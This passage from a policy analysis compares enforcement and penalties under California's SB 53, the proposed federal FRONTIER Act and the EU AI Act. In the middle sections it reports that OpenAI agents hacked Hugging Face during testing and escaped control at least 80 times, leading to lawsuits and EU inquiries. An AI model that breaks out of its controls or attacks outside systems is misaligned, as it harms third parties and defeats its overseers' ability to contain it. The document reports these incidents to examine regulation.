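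The bill also allows for the possibility that no suitable verifiers exist at first. The duty to hire one would begin up to a year after the Under Secretary licensed a verifier able to take on a client. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers might have no verifier until about eighteen months after the Act became law, or later if licensing was slow. If nobody qualified, the duty would never begin. This is a sensible way to avoid sham assessments, but until the duty began, the compliance audit would be the only regular outside check.

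Illinois can penalise auditors, but the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A lawsuit could succeed only if someone had died or been seriously injured and the plaintiff proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might lead more organisations to become verifiers, but one that was merely careless could lose its licence and reputation without having to pay damages to victims.

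Outside checkers also rely on the company's own records. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. If a company has no internal audit in practice either, an outside auditor has to rely mostly on records from the teams whose work it is checking.

### Who can act, and what they have done

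In California, only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's publication and reporting duties. Private parties cannot sue over these breaches, though employees can sue over retaliation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Breaches may therefore go unpunished if the attorney general lacks staff or has other priorities.

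The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general enforce its reporting, audit and verification duties alongside the U.S. attorney general, if they signed up to receive the reports. But a federal lawsuit would pause any state lawsuit over the same violations. A federal government that wanted to protect a company could sue first and pursue the case weakly, delaying a state that would have pursued it harder. The state could resume only if the court dismissed the federal case without a binding decision on the merits. The bill would also ban new state obligations. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, that clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States might therefore lose their own rules and be left to enforce the federal ones.

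No penalty under SB 53 had been publicly reported by early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. California's main action so far relies on laws older than SB 53. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July attack in which its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law.

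SB 53 may have been a poor fit for the Hugging Face attack, because most of its reportable incidents involve death or injury, and the attack compromised computers. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, even if no one was hurt.

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). Bonta argues in part that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls while missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. If the court accepts this argument, companies could be liable for safety promises they make publicly, even if those promises appear in no compliance framework. Anthropic's RSP would then carry more legal risk than its separation from the compliance document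 suggests. Companies might respond by making fewer promises.

The case also shows how hard it is to get information. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena for details of cybersecurity incidents and risks. According to the complaint, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, OpenAI replied with "just a smattering of publicly available information", company blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents.

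OpenAI disputes this, saying it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has tested either account. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge could order better monitoring of AI agents, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. A settlement before trial could keep much of that evidence private.

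Other American authorities are at earlier stages. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating the industry, and fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its Hugging Face records. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm to chatbot users, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), but those cases do not concern frontier safety rules.

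The European Commission has used its AI Act powers more directly, though it has not fined a frontier developer under them. On 2 August 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and late that month it sent its first binding requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two groups of requests. In the first, the office asked leading developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitored models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

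A company that gives the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers can face a fine for that alone. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. California had to go to court after OpenAI's replies to its subpoenas. With these powers, the EU may get information sooner, but nobody has yet seen how the Commission handles a developer that resists.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, and whether any of the incidents had affected Europe. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg's unnamed sources, reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. The companies may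 have a defence, because the AI Act exempts some research activities and the agents escaped during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the Commission could instead treat the escapes as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

### What a penalty would cost

The maximum penalties differ enormously for a large company. The table applies them to a developer with $47 billion in annual revenue.

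| Law | Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | About 0.002% |
| FRONTIER Act (not enacted) | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million for one violation lasting a year | About 0.8% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About $1.4 billion | 3% |

The developer takes in $1 million about every eleven minutes. Even eighty violations of SB 53 would cost it at most $80 million, or 0.17% of its revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act, the total depends on how long a violation continues. A developer that filed an incident report ten days late could owe $10 million, while one that refused for a year to hire an auditor could owe $365 million. The EU figure comes from cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, which gives inadequate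 safeguards as an example of a breach that could lead to such a fine. For a company this size, 3% of turnover is far more than €15 million, so the percentage sets the limit.

Whether these penalties would deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rule and how likely it is to get caught. Suppose the developer has promised a safety test that would delay a new model by a month, and the model would add 5% to its revenue. Waiting would cost about $196 million. Skipping the test, if the violation lasted thirty days, would risk a penalty of $1 million under SB 53 or $30 million under the FRONTIER Act. A company that considered only money would skip the test under either law.

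The EU's maximum fine of $1.4 billion is well above the cost of waiting. But if the developer thought it had only a one-in-ten chance of paying that fine, the expected cost would be about $140 million, and it would still expect to save money by skipping the test. The chance would have to reach about 14% before waiting became cheaper. Better audits could deter this developer without a larger fine, but under SB 53 even certain detection would not deter it.

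A fixed amount has the opposite effect on small companies. The open-weight start-up in the earlier comparison of thresholds has $50 million in annual revenue, yet the FRONTIER Act would class it as a large developer. A year-long violation could cost it $365 million, more than seven years of revenue. The EU's €15 million alternative would also be severe for a company that size. Regulators and courts can impose less than the maximum, but they would have less adjusting to do if the penalty were a percentage of revenue with no large fixed minimum.

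The FRONTIER Act has a higher penalty, up to $10 million per violation per day, for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. If the developer with $47 billion in annual revenue ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days, it could owe $450 million, still just under 1% of that revenue. The threat of prison for wilful violations might worry its executives more.

California's suit against OpenAI seeks remedies that, unlike SB 53's penalties, have no fixed cap. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* mentions financial penalties, and Bonta also wants the court to order changes in how the company works and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls dangerous. Taking away those profits would remove the financial reason to cut corners. But the court would first have to decide how much OpenAI earned from lax testing, which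 may be hard to show because one of the models involved had not yet gone on sale.
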